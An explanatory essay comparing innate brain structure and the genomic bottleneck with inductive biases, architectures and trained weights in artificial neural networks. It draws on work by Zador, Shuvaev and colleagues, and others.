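# Innate structure and learned weights in the human brain and in artificial neural networks

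## What are inductive biases, learned weights and innate structure?

The human brain and artificial neural networks are both large collections of simple elements whose connections change as they learn. Both also have structure before any learning starts. Evolution shaped the layout of a newborn's brain, which is inherited through the genome. Engineers choose the layout of an artificial network, and training then sets the strengths of its connections. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers who compare these systems often ask whether innate structure, meaning structure that develops under the guidance of the genome without learning from the outside world, does for a brain what an "inductive bias" does for a network. They also ask how the number of connections that experience can adjust in a brain compares with the number of adjustable values in a large AI model.

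### Neurons, units and weights

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells. When its combined input passes a threshold, it fires, sending a brief electrical pulse along its fibre. A synapse is the junction through which one neuron affects another. Some synapses excite the receiving cell and others inhibit it, and their strength can change. *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) describes one well-established form of change, Hebbian plasticity, in which a synapse's strength changes according to how the activity of the two cells it connects is correlated.

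An artificial unit is a much simplified neuron. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. A common function turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With inputs 1 and 2, weights 0.5 and −1, and a constant of zero, the total is −1.5 and the output is 0. A weight is usually compared to the strength of a synapse. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, which training adjusts, and the weights soon outnumber the constants as a network grows. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) counts N² weights and N constants for a network of N units with every possible connection, so 1,000 units have a million weights and 1,000 constants.

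Training usually begins from random weights, called the network's initialisation, so the first outputs are useless. Engineers supply examples and a measure of error, called the loss. The backpropagation algorithm then calculates how the loss would change with each weight, working from the last layer of units back to the first. Each weight moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats many times. The architecture, which is the pattern of units and permitted connections, normally stays fixed.

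### Why data alone cannot choose a generalisation

Zador offers a small puzzle: what comes next in 2, 4, 6, 8? The natural answer is 10, the next value on the straight line f(x) = 2x. But a polynomial of degree four has five coefficients, and four points cannot pin down five coefficients. The formula

f(x) = 2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)

passes through all four points whatever the value of c, because the added product is zero at each of them. At the fifth place it gives 10 + 24c. Setting c to 0 gives 10, setting it to 4/3 gives 42, and some value of c gives any other number one likes. All these curves fit the data perfectly, so the choice of 10 has to come from somewhere else.

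An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit its data equally well. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the standard definition in 1980. According to *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), he counted as bias anything, apart from an exact fit with the training examples, that leads a learner to pick one generalisation rather than another.

A bias can be hard or soft. Allowing only straight lines is a hard bias, since no amount of data could then produce a curve. For a soft bias, Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends keeping the high-degree polynomial and adding a penalty to the loss. The penalty is the sum of γʲwⱼ² over all the coefficients, where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is greater than 1, so higher powers are penalised more. With γ = 2, the penalty is 8 for the line through Zador's points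 and about 19,500 for the curve that ends at 42. A learner that minimises the loss plus the penalty stays close to the line, but enough further data could still move it to the curve.

Stated as the probabilities that a learner gives to hypotheses before it sees data, an inductive bias becomes a prior. Wilson uses a theorem that converts a prior into a need for examples. Suppose that a learner settles on a hypothesis whose prior probability was P, that it has n training examples, and that errors run from 0 to 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

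error on new data ≤ error on training data + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

Guaranteeing a gap of no more than 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 500 examples if P is 2⁻¹⁰ and about 35,000 if P is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so a learner whose prior favours the right answer needs fewer examples.

The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s show that no prior favours the right answer on every problem. One of them, as described by Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, states that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible yes-or-no classification problems. This is because, for every problem in which the answer for some unseen example is yes, there is another problem that is identical except that the answer for that example is no, so any guess is right for one problem and wrong for the other.

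The theorem constrains learners less in practice than it might seem to. Goldblum and colleagues point out that almost all of those possible problems are patternless noise, whereas real data share a good deal of structure. They rearranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images, and networks built for vision still generalised on them. So a learner needs some bias, but not a different one for each task.

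Statisticians use "bias" in another sense in the bias-variance trade-off. If the same kind of model is fitted to many samples from one source, bias is the error that remains in the average fit because the model is too rigid to follow the true pattern, and variance is how much the fit changes from sample to sample. A straight line has low variance, but high bias if the true pattern is curved. A very flexible polynomial has little bias but overfits, meaning that it fits the noise in each sample. On the classical account, error on new data therefore falls and then rises as models grow, and Zador relied on that account to explain why large networks need large amounts of labelled data.

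In modern networks, error on new data often rises until the network is just large enough to fit its training data exactly, then falls again as the network grows further. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) connects this "double descent" to inductive bias. Wilson reproduces it with simple linear models and attributes the success of oversized models to a soft preference for simple solutions. The number of parameters does not by itself determine how much data a learner needs, including when brains are compared with AI models.

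### An architecture as a bias

A network's first layer might turn an image of 28 by 28 pixels into a 26 by 26 map of where some feature, such as a vertical edge, appears. If every pixel connects to every point on the map, the layer needs 784 × 676 = 529,984 weights. If each point receives input only from the 3 by 3 patch of pixels beneath it, the layer needs 9 × 676 = 6,084 weights. If all 676 points also share the same nine weights, the layer needs only those nine and acts as a single filter that slides across the image.

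Networks with such filters are called convolutional networks. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) name the two assumptions behind the reduction in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*. Locality is the assumption that neighbouring pixels are more closely related than distant ones, and it reduces the number of weights from 529,984 to 6,084. Translation invariance is the assumption that a feature looks the same wherever it appears, and it reduces the number further to 9.

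Neither assumption contains any knowledge of edges, so training still has to find the nine numbers. The full layer could do anything the filter can. Wilson describes a convolutional network as a fully connected one from which engineers have removed some weights and tied others together. The architecture narrows the candidates to a much smaller set, nearly all of them sensible for photographs. If the top of every image needed different treatment from the bottom, nine shared weights could not provide it.

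### Six places for built-in information

Architecture is one of several places where a learner can hold information that it did not learn. In *Origins of language* (1999), the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman tabulated "ways to be innate", pairing features of brains with features of networks. His table covered connection weights, architecture (including learning rules) and timing. *Beyond the reducing valve* (2026) lists the objective and the training data among the things researchers vary when they model the brain with networks. Together, the two sources give six places: architecture, initial weights, learning rule, objective or reward, selection of input, and timing of plasticity.

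The brain's long-range pathways are an example of architecture, since they determine which region of the cortex receives signals from which sense. The sliding filter is an example in artificial networks. Initial weights matter for the defensive response of mice to a looming shape, which Zador mentions. This reaction is innate, so it needs connections of roughly the right strength from the start. Engineers can likewise start a network from well-chosen weights instead of random ones.

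A learning rule can strongly favour some conclusions over others, as flavour aversion shows. In *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025) let mice drink grape Kool-Aid and, half an hour later, gave them an injection that made them ill. Two days afterwards, mice that had been new to the flavour avoided it, while mice that had tasted it on four earlier days still preferred it to water. A single pairing of flavour and illness is enough to produce an aversion, even with a delay of several hours, but the learning rule links the illness to unfamiliar food.

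A comparable example for networks needs only two weights. Suppose the only training example requires that w₁ + w₂ = 2, which (2, 0), (1, 1) and (5, −3) all satisfy. Ordinary training changes both weights by equal amounts, so it reaches (1, 1) from (0, 0) but (2.5, −0.5) from (3, 0). The data are the same in both cases, so the training rule and the starting point determine which solution is reached. In large networks this effect is called implicit bias, and *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) treats it as the probable cause of double descent.

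Objectives and rewards define what a learner aims for. Animals have an evolved attraction to sweet, salty and calorie-rich food and an innate aversion to bitter tastes, according to *A midbrain circuit for high-fat-food induced conditioned taste aversion* (2026). An artificial network is trained to reduce a loss. The teaching signal can also come from a crude circuit inside the learner. In *Learning spatial hearing via innate mechanisms*, Chu, Luk and Goodman (2025) simulated a listener that guesses where a sound is, turns that way and listens again. A fixed circuit then indicates only whether the sound is now to the left or the right, and a trainable network shifts its guesses accordingly. The network reached a mean error of 2.7 degrees around the full circle, although the fixed circuit cannot distinguish front from back.

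Newborns turn their heads towards sounds. This reflex is a built-in way of selecting input, because it affects what the baby sees and hears next. Engineers select a network's input when they choose training data or add altered copies of it. For example, adding copies of each photograph with the contents moved sideways teaches a network much the same assumption that the sliding filter builds into the architecture.

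In *Astrocyte glucocorticoid receptor signalling restricts neuronal plasticity*, Gegenhuber, Sonoda and colleagues (2026) place the mouse's critical period for balancing input from the two eyes at about 21 to 28 days after birth, with closure around day 35. Temporarily blocking one eye early in life leaves the visual cortex persistently unresponsive to that eye. Many training schedules for artificial networks similarly make weight changes smaller as training proceeds.

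Whether all six count as inductive biases depends on the definition. Mitchell's narrow definition covers only what decides between hypotheses that fit the same data. Architecture, initial weights and learning rule clearly qualify. Objectives qualify only in some cases. Wilson's penalty on high powers does, but a taste for sugar does not, because it determines what the animal seeks rather than how it chooses between two interpretations of the same evidence. Selection of input does not qualify because it changes the data. Timing is harder to classify because a schedule of shrinking weight changes can produce a different solution from the same examples, much as a different learning rule would, whereas a critical period mostly determines which experiences count as data.

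Gordon and Desjardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, define inductive bias broadly, as any factor that influences which hypotheses a learner can form or will select. Battaglia and colleagues include altered training data and training curricula, and Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, include pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, on broad data. If the term is this broad, innate structure is an inductive bias more or less by definition, whereas in the narrow sense that claim still has to be investigated.

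### Starting well and learning fast

Built-in structure can improve performance before any learning, or it can make later learning faster, and it can do one without the other. For example, a spider can hunt from birth, but we can't infer from this how quickly it would learn something new.

In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) come close to isolating the effect of starting weights. Their networks had to use only five labelled examples to work out a hidden rule, such as "not red, and large", that sorted 16 objects into two classes. Networks with random starting weights scored about 50% after one round of weight changes, no better than guessing, and between 64% and 73% after 200 rounds. The researchers also used meta-learning, which trains on many tasks to find starting weights from which a new task is easy to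 learn. Those networks scored between 82% and 86% after a single round. Their starting weights made rules of that type easier to learn, but could not have contained the answers, because each test had a new rule. But in other experiments, networks of every architecture failed on tasks very different from those they had trained on.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes says that a system "learns from scratch" if its output is useless at first and becomes useful only through learning within a lifetime. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (Byrnes, 2026) distinguishes this from a blank slate, since such a system can have an elaborate innate architecture and innate learning rules, and hence a strong inductive bias.

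Many abilities are partly innate and partly learned. The rat's hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular spot. Zador notes that a map of space emerges the first time a young rat explores an open area outside the nest, so the tendency to form a map is innate, but the rat has to learn the map's contents in each new place.

Zador considers whether evolution should favour innate ability or learning by comparing a species that has 98% of its adult ability at birth with one that has 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. If both reach the same adult level, the first species has the advantage because more of its young survive the month and its generations are shorter. The second can still do better if learning gives it greater ability as an adult. For example, an inborn tendency to look for trees helps a fruit-eating animal, but the animal has to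 learn where this year's groves are because its genome cannot encode their locations.

### Two loops, and two meanings of "learning"

Machine learning researchers use "learning" to mean any fitting of parameters to data, while neuroscientists and psychologists use it to mean a lasting change in behaviour as a result of experience. Neuroscientists would not call the retina's wiring learned to the extent that it follows genetic rules that do not depend on experience, even though those rules evolved through the successes and failures of countless animals.

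Zador therefore describes two nested processes of optimisation. Evolution is the outer loop and runs across generations. Learning is the inner loop and runs within one life. Training a network from random weights has to do the work of both, so the amount of data it consumes is not directly comparable with what one child sees and hears. (Whether pretraining is a fair stand-in for evolution is in dispute.)

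The loops also affect each other. In Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan's 1987 model, which Peter Turney (1996) re-examined in *How to Shift Bias*, each of 1,000 simulated individuals has 20 genes. Each gene sets a switch correctly, sets it wrongly, or leaves it open to trial and error during life. Only the combination with all 20 switches correct brings any benefit, and individuals that find it sooner in their 1,000 guesses leave more offspring. Without trial and error, a random individual would have about one chance in a million of having the correct combination, and it would probably not appear within 50 generations. With trial and error, average fitness reached about 11.6 out of a possible 20 after 50 generations, when 55% of the genes were correct settings and 45% were still open. The open share kept falling in a longer run, because learning takes time and individuals that need less of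 it leave more offspring in a stable environment.

Turney interprets this as a two-level search in which learning searches for a good hypothesis and evolution searches for a good bias, which tends to start weak and grow stronger. Real evolution is more constrained than the model, where each switch has its own gene. Evolution can shape synapses only through the genome, which is far too small to specify each one.

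## How much of the brain's wiring can the genome specify?

The human genome has about three billion base pairs, each of which can take one of four forms. Specifying one of four forms takes two bits, so the genome can hold at most about 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes. Zador compared this capacity with the length of a complete list of the brain's connections and found the genome far too small to hold the list. Neuroscientists call this mismatch the genomic bottleneck.

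### The size of the gap

A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons. Identifying one of them takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, just as identifying one of eight objects takes three. Zador assumes at least 1,000 synapses per neuron, which makes 10¹⁴ connections, so a list of every neuron's targets would need

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

Zador's paper gives the shortfall as "at least six orders of magnitude", or a factor of at least a million, but its own figures give slightly less. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), from the same group as Zador, estimate five to six orders in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. They counted only the cortex, with about 10¹⁰ neurons, and used rounder numbers.

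Other ways of counting the bits make little difference. The order in which a neuron's 1,000 targets are listed carries no information, and a code that ignores it needs about 28 bits per connection instead of 37. *Quantifying Resource Use in Computations* (2009) uses only 20 bits to identify the neuron at the other end of a synapse, assuming that it belongs to a local population of a million. Adding the synapse's timing and its position on the receiving cell brings the paper's total to about 50. At anywhere between 20 and 50 bits per connection, the list is still more than 300,000 times too long.

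### The worm and the fly

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that a table with one yes-or-no entry for every pair of neurons would take about 90,000 bits (302²), while the worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits. Zador therefore treats the worm as the extreme case in which a genome could contain a lookup table of the whole nervous system.

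The fruit fly is close to the crossover point. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (Schlegel, Yin and colleagues, 2024) describes a connectome, or wiring map, with 139,255 neurons and about 15.1 million connections. Identifying each connection's target takes about 17 bits, so a list of all the connections would fill most of the fly's genome, leaving little room to specify the rest of its body.

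| Animal | Neurons | Connections | Bits to list every target | Genome capacity in bits | List ÷ genome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 302 | about 7,000 | 6 × 10⁴ | 2 × 10⁸ | 0.0003 |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 | 15.1 million | 2.6 × 10⁸ | about 3 × 10⁸ | slightly under 1 |
| Human | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁴ | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10⁹ | 600,000 |

The worm's genome has room for a list of its neural connections, but the worm may not use one. More than 6,000 pairs of its cells are connected, and *Multiple conserved cell adhesion protein interactions mediate neural wiring* argues that a reasonable number of genes could specify so many pairs only through combinations of surface proteins. The wiring also varies from worm to worm. *Total Wiring Length Minimization of C. elegans Neural Network* reports that more than 75% of synapses are reproducible, and *Comparative connectomics of two distantly related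 nematode species* reports large variability across worm connectomes, although some of those came from larvae and some from adults.

### Rules in place of a list

A wiring rule can stay the same length however many neurons it applies to, whereas a list of connections gets longer as the brain grows. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size. Shuvaev and colleagues add the condition that neurons connect only to neighbours of the opposite type, which takes almost no extra information to specify and produces a more complicated network.

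Molecular tags allow more selective rules. The model in *Constructing graphs from genetic encodings* gives each neuron a barcode of binary digits, which stand for the presence or absence of particular molecules. With five digits, one rule might connect every neuron whose barcode starts with 101 to every neuron whose barcode starts with 110. Four barcodes match each pattern, so the rule creates 16 connections. Listing those 16 pairs individually would take 160 bits, while the rule takes about 16, because each of its ten positions is on, off or ignored. Barcodes of 37 digits would be enough to give every neuron in a human brain its own label, and a rule would still take fewer than 120 bits.

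The saving depends on specifying the barcodes with little genetic information. Assigning 10¹¹ of them one at a time would take about 600 times the capacity of the genome. *Complex computation from developmental priors* uses a similar model, in which wiring depends on the genes each neuron expresses. The model starts when most cells have already specialised and moved into place, so earlier development has to produce the barcodes, and it needs compact rules to do so.

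The projection from the eye to the midbrain shows how real tags work. *Sperry versus Hebb* (2008) describes how axons from the retina carry different amounts of proteins called Ephs, while their target carries matching proteins called ephrins. For example, axons with a lot of EphB grow towards regions rich in ephrin-B. Gradients of a few proteins can therefore put a very large number of axons into roughly the right order. Electrical activity then sharpens the map, because neighbouring cells in the retina tend to fire together. Blocking that activity disrupts the map.

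*A Theory of Natural Intelligence* (2022) gives activity a larger role. Axons arrive in more or less random order, spontaneous activity changes their synapses, and the changed synapses alter the activity in turn, until the map is stable. The paper proposes this kind of self-organisation as the short algorithm behind brain wiring in general. Since spontaneous activity does not come from the outside world, its effects still count as innate. But some circuits seem to develop without it. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (Lachi, Huang and colleagues) cites an experiment in which researchers blocked all neuronal activity in developing fish. As soon as activity returned, the fish could swim and respond appropriately to visual stimuli.

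Timing can serve as a rule too. In the models that *From Caenorhabditis elegans to the Human Connectome* (2014) describes, neurons form synapses only during certain periods of development. The number of periods determines how many modules the network has, their length affects the modules' size, and their overlap affects how strongly the modules connect to each other.

Repetition saves even more information. Neuroscientists have long speculated that the neocortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit. Listing every connection in a circuit of 10,000 neurons with ten million internal connections would take about 1.3 × 10⁸ bits, or 2% of the genome's capacity. Ten million copies of that circuit would contain as many neurons as the brain, although connecting the copies to each other would require further rules.

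Shuvaev and colleagues doubt that rules like these are enough. A repeated module can make cells in the visual cortex sensitive to edges, but it cannot directly encode a spider's ability to build a web or a rat's innate fear of fox odour. These abilities depend on particular connections that differ from their neighbours, and each exception to a general rule lengthens the description.

### The genome as a generative model

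*The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) replaces older metaphors for the genome with an idea familiar in machine learning, a description much smaller than the thing it produces. The parts of a blueprint correspond to parts of the finished object, but the parts of a genome do not. The blueprint metaphor also leaves no room for the differences between genetically identical animals raised in nearly identical conditions. "Program" suggests an explicit sequence of instructions. Mitchell and Cheney prefer "recipe", since a baker relies on chemistry that isn't written in the recipe, but they find that this metaphor explains little about the mechanism.

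They propose that the genome encodes a generative model of the organism, and they compare it to a variational autoencoder. This kind of network takes in, say, pictures of horses and passes them through a middle layer too small to store them. Training therefore forces the network to represent what horses have in common as a short set of numbers, called latent variables. The second half of the network, the decoder, turns such numbers back into pictures. Each latent variable is a range of probable values instead of a fixed value, so the decoder can draw new horses that differ in detail.

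In the analogy, evolution is the encoder, DNA holds the latent variables, and development is the decoder. DNA sequences determine how strongly proteins and RNA molecules bind to one another and to DNA, and this binding controls which genes are active in which cells. Mitchell and Cheney treat the genes as a network and these binding strengths as its weights, which natural selection has adjusted.

On this view, a genome specifies a range of likely brains rather than one particular brain. Lachi and colleagues turn this idea into a working model. They divide neurons into types, and the simulated genome contains only the average strength of the connections between each pair of types and how much that strength varies. Each individual's weights are a random sample from these distributions. With 1,000 types, the genome needs two million numbers, whether the brain has ten thousand neurons or ten billion.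 Lachi and colleagues call these numbers priors over the weights, using "prior" in a sense close to that in machine learning.

Chance also accounts for part of the 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) emphasises that noise in development and gene expression produces differences in brain wiring that nobody could predict from the genome. A complete list of one person's connections would include these chance differences, which the genome does not have to store.

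Mitchell and Cheney limit the analogy because a trained decoder is fixed, whereas an embryo builds its decoder as it grows, with each new type of cell reading the same DNA differently. They do not claim that the genome is an autoencoder, and they leave open how much the self-organising behaviour of cells contributes. The analogy makes it easier to see how a small genome could produce a large brain, but it does not provide an estimate of how much innate knowledge the genome could hold.

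### What the limit rules out

A genome of 6 × 10⁹ bits can have at most 2 to the power of 6 × 10⁹ different sequences. There are roughly 2 to the power of 3.7 × 10¹⁵ possible wirings, so genomes of this size could exactly specify only a tiny fraction of them. This limit applies to arbitrary wirings. A short rule encoded in the genome could still place every synapse, so the limit does not imply that experience determines most of them.

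A short description can also specify a complex network. Zador gives the example of an instruction to find, given the rules of Go, the network that plays Go as well as possible. The instruction fits on one line, but the resulting network would be extremely intricate. Finding it takes an enormous search, which an embryo cannot run. Innate wiring therefore needs a short description that growing cells can follow.

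How much the limit matters depends on how regular real wiring is. *Compression-based inference of network motif sets* (2023) measured this by looking for shorter descriptions of mapped nervous systems. One map of the worm has 309 neurons and 2,955 connections, and describing it as a random network takes about 19,000 bits. The best model, which used simple statistics such as recurring small patterns of connections, shortened that description by 2,167 bits, or about 11%. The paper found some regularity in every map it examined. Its method used only the pattern of connections, so a description that also used the cells' positions or genes might be much shorter.

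Fly neurons fall into repeated types, so their wiring can be given a still shorter description. Schlegel and colleagues sorted the neurons into 8,453 types. They define a type as a group of cells that each resemble cells in another fly's brain more closely than any other cell in the same brain, so the types capture what development reproduces from one fly to the next. A table recording whether each pair of neurons is connected would need about 19 billion bits, while a table for each pair of types would need about 71 million. The smaller table omits differences between cells of the same type, some of which may matter. Nobody has a comparable map of a human brain, so the length of the shortest description of its wiring is unknown.

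### How much of the genome is available

The figure of 750 megabytes assumes that every base pair does something useful, and most of them probably don't. *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals* (Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues, 2023) aligned the genomes of 240 species and estimates that at least 332 million bases, or 10.7% of the human genome, have changed less than they would have without natural selection. An earlier estimate in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) was somewhat lower, at 253 million bases according to *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023).

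Comparisons across mammals can miss DNA that matters only in humans and their close relatives. Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*, used genetic variation among living people instead. They inferred that mutations are harmful in about 7–9% of the DNA that does not code for proteins. This is close to the other estimates, although the method is quite different.

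The ENCODE consortium reached a much higher figure, assigning a possible function to more than 80% of the genome. *Evidence for widespread existence of functional novel and non-canonical human transcripts* explains that this approach counts biochemical events, such as a protein binding to DNA, even though they may make no difference to the organism. Ponting notes that 88% of the 15.6 million binding sites examined in the mammal study showed no conservation. *Genomic indicators of gene function* describes the stricter "selected effect" definition, under which DNA is functional only if it affects fitness or shows evolutionary constraint. This definition suits the question of innate knowledge better, because selection can store information only in DNA that affects survival or reproduction.

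At two bits each, 332 million bases hold 83 megabytes, and the gap grows from a factor of 600,000 to about 5.6 million. Zador's "at least six orders of magnitude" is therefore right for the functional genome. If all of this DNA encoded a list of connections, it could specify about 18 million out of 10¹⁴. The true capacity is probably less than 83 megabytes, because a position where two or three of the four bases work equally well holds less than two bits.

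The brain's share of the functional genome is harder to define. Mitchell and Cheney point out that embryos use the same proteins in different combinations in many parts of the body, so nobody can neatly assign each stretch of DNA to one organ. If half of the functional genome mattered for the brain's wiring, that would be about 40 megabytes, and a tenth would be about 8 megabytes.

Zador suggests that the bottleneck may be an advantage because it favours simple, general wiring rules, much as a penalty on complicated curves favours a straight line. In support, he notes that the marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times the size of ours, so genomes can be much larger. This is weak evidence, because a human genome 40 times larger would still be about 15,000 times too small to list the brain's connections. Length also does not seem to limit the genome's useful information, since some nine-tenths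 of our DNA shows no sign of selection. The limit is more likely the difficulty of keeping each useful base free of harmful mutations.

### Information from outside the genome

An embryo inherits more than DNA. The egg supplies proteins and membranes, and its chromosomes carry chemical packaging that affects which genes are accessible. Proponents of developmental systems theory in biology regard the genome as one inherited resource among many, along with the cell, the environment and, in some species, culture. Mitchell and Cheney accept that development needs all of these, but they note that the previous generation's genomes directed the making of the egg's proteins and packaging. Most of what the egg contributes is therefore not an independent store of information about how to build a brain.

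Physics shortens the description a genome needs, much as built-in functions shorten a computer program. Proteins fold, membranes stretch and cells stick together without any instructions for doing so. But the laws of physics are the same for every species, so they cannot by themselves explain behaviors that differ between species, such as a rat's fear of foxes.

Environmental cues can have large effects while supplying little information. Temperature determines sex in some reptiles, and in many ants the same genome can produce a worker, a soldier or a queen. The cue selects among forms the genome already makes possible, and choosing one of three takes less than two bits. Culture can pass on far more information, but the brain acquires it through learning, so it does not add to what is innate.

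### Code, genome and trained weights

A few hundred lines of code can define the architecture of a language model, while the weights of a trillion-parameter model fill two terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. The genome is between the two in size.

| | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Code that defines a language model's architecture | tens of kilobytes |
| Functional part of the human genome | 63–83 megabytes |
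| Whole human genome | 750 megabytes |
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 2 terabytes |

The functional genome is thousands of times larger than the code. It has room for much more than a general layout, including learning rules, rewards, the timing of critical periods and a good many specific circuits. As plain English text, 83 megabytes would be about 14 million words. (The code also depends on software libraries that are not included in its size, much as the genome depends on the machinery of the cell.)

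The two terabytes of weights, however, are at least 24,000 times larger than the functional genome. At 16 bits per weight, the genome's 83 functional megabytes could hold only about 40 million separately chosen weights. A person could be born with the equivalent of a large model's trained weights only if those weights were regular enough to compress by a factor of tens of thousands. Some compression is possible, since engineers often store weights in four bits instead of 16 with little loss. The weights also contain everything the model learned from its data, so it is fairer to compare them with an adult's brain than with a newborn's.

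In transfer learning, engineers start a network on a new task with most or all of the weights it learned on an old one. Zador contrasts this with inheritance in animals, which pass on only what fits in the genome. To test how much ability can survive such a reduction, Shuvaev and colleagues compressed trained networks into much smaller artificial genomes.

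## Can compact wiring rules make a network useful before it learns?

On small tasks, compact wiring rules can make a network useful before it learns. Shuvaev and colleagues compressed image classifiers into artificial genomes with 92 to 1,038 times fewer parameters. The networks they rebuilt from those genomes classified most test images correctly before any further training. It is less clear whether compact rules also help a network learn.

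### One network that generates another

The method uses two networks. The large one, called the p-network (for "phenotype"), performs the task. The small one, called the g-network (for "genomic"), supplies the large one's weights. The g-network takes a binary label for each of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it once for every connection produces a complete p-network.

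One task used MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The p-network had 784 inputs, 800 hidden units and 10 outputs, with 636,010 parameters. Each unit had a label of ten binary digits. A pixel's label gave its row and column, and a hidden unit's label was its number from 1 to 800. Each layer of connections had its own g-network, with 20 inputs for the two labels, two small hidden layers and one output. In the version with 322-fold compression, a g-network with 951 parameters generated all 627,200 weights between the image and the hidden layer.

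Training repeated this cycle 500 times:

1. Train the p-network briefly on the task, starting from random weights in the first cycle. For MNIST, each round used 10,000 images.
2. Train the g-networks to predict the p-network's new weights from the labels. They are too small to reproduce every weight, so they learn an approximation.
3. Replace the p-network's weights with the g-networks' output, and start the next cycle from there.

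Compressing a finished network once would be simpler, but its weights might contain few regularities that a small g-network could capture. In the repeated cycle, the third step discards whatever the g-networks cannot represent, and the next round of training repairs the damage. The p-network therefore moves towards weights that both work well and follow compact rules. Shuvaev and colleagues express the goal as minimising

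E₀(G) + λH(G),

where E₀(G) is the error of the p-network that genome G produces, before further training, H(G) is the amount of information in G, and λ sets the trade-off between them. In practice, they chose a size for the g-networks and minimised the error.

The compression figures leave out the labels, which take no effort to assign in a computer, whereas a real embryo has to give each neuron its molecular tags. The pixel labels also carry information about the layout of the image, because neighbouring rows or columns have codes that differ in only one digit.

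### Accuracy before further training

The second image task was CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories such as aeroplanes, cars and cats. Its p-network was convolutional, with nine layers and about 1.4 million weights. Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on either task.

| Task | Compression | Correct before further training | Correct when fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 322-fold | 94% | about 98% |
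| MNIST digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | about 98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

Accuracy fell more on the photographs, even at much lower compression, so harder tasks may allow less compression. A list of the brain's connections would be hundreds of thousands or millions of times larger than the human genome, far more than any of these compression factors. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that a g-network's minimum size depends on the length of the labels, and that doubling the number of neurons adds only one digit to each label. Much larger networks could therefore allow much higher compression, but nobody knows how well a brain-sized network built this way would perform.

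The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. On the Atari game BeamRider, their 3.3-million-parameter p-network kept almost all of its trained performance at 492-fold compression and still played very well at about 3,500-fold. SpaceInvaders gave similar results. However, BeamRider is a lenient test, because full training only about doubled an untrained network's score.

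HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal, is more demanding, because a network with random weights cannot move it forward. After 4.9-fold compression, the network ran nearly as well on its first attempt as after thousands of episodes of training. This p-network had only 6,092 parameters, which may explain the mild compression. Ordinary training often produced a cheetah that tumbled on its head or slid along on its back, which earned as much reward as running. Cheetahs controlled by the compressed networks used only conventional gaits.

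### A head start is different from faster learning

On CIFAR-10, compression did not help later learning, although Shuvaev and colleagues had expected it to. The compressed networks started with higher accuracy but then improved at the ordinary rate. When the researchers shifted each learning curve sideways to begin where a randomly initialised network reached the same accuracy, the curves matched, so the compressed weights behaved like those of a partly trained network.

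These weights contained a good deal of knowledge about the ten categories, but they showed no sign of improving how the network generalised from further examples. Accuracy was measured on images the network had not trained on, so a better inductive bias should have made the curve steeper. The head start still reduces the data needed to reach a given accuracy. An animal could therefore seem to learn from very little experience simply because it started with more knowledge.

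As in Zador's comparison of two species, a head start can be an evolutionary advantage by itself. In a simple population model, Shuvaev and colleagues made each individual's risk of death depend on its error rate. Individuals that began with high accuracy replaced those that had to learn everything within several dozen generations. (The model does not explain why young mammals are helpless for so long, as the researchers acknowledge.)

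A control experiment on MNIST gave the opposite result. Shuffling the weights of the 322-fold g-networks kept the same values but assigned them to the wrong connections. The shuffled network started at 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, but then learned markedly faster than one with ordinary random weights. The initial ability to recognise digits therefore depended on the arrangement of the weights, while at least part of the faster learning depended only on their values.

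*Transfusion* (2019) reports a similar effect in networks trained first on everyday photographs and then on medical images. Between the two, the researchers replaced each layer's weights with random ones that had the same mean and variance. This destroyed every learned feature, but the networks still trained faster than usual. A genome could supply this benefit with two numbers per layer. The benefit probably doesn't count as an inductive bias in the narrow sense, because well-scaled weights can speed up training without changing which solution the network reaches.

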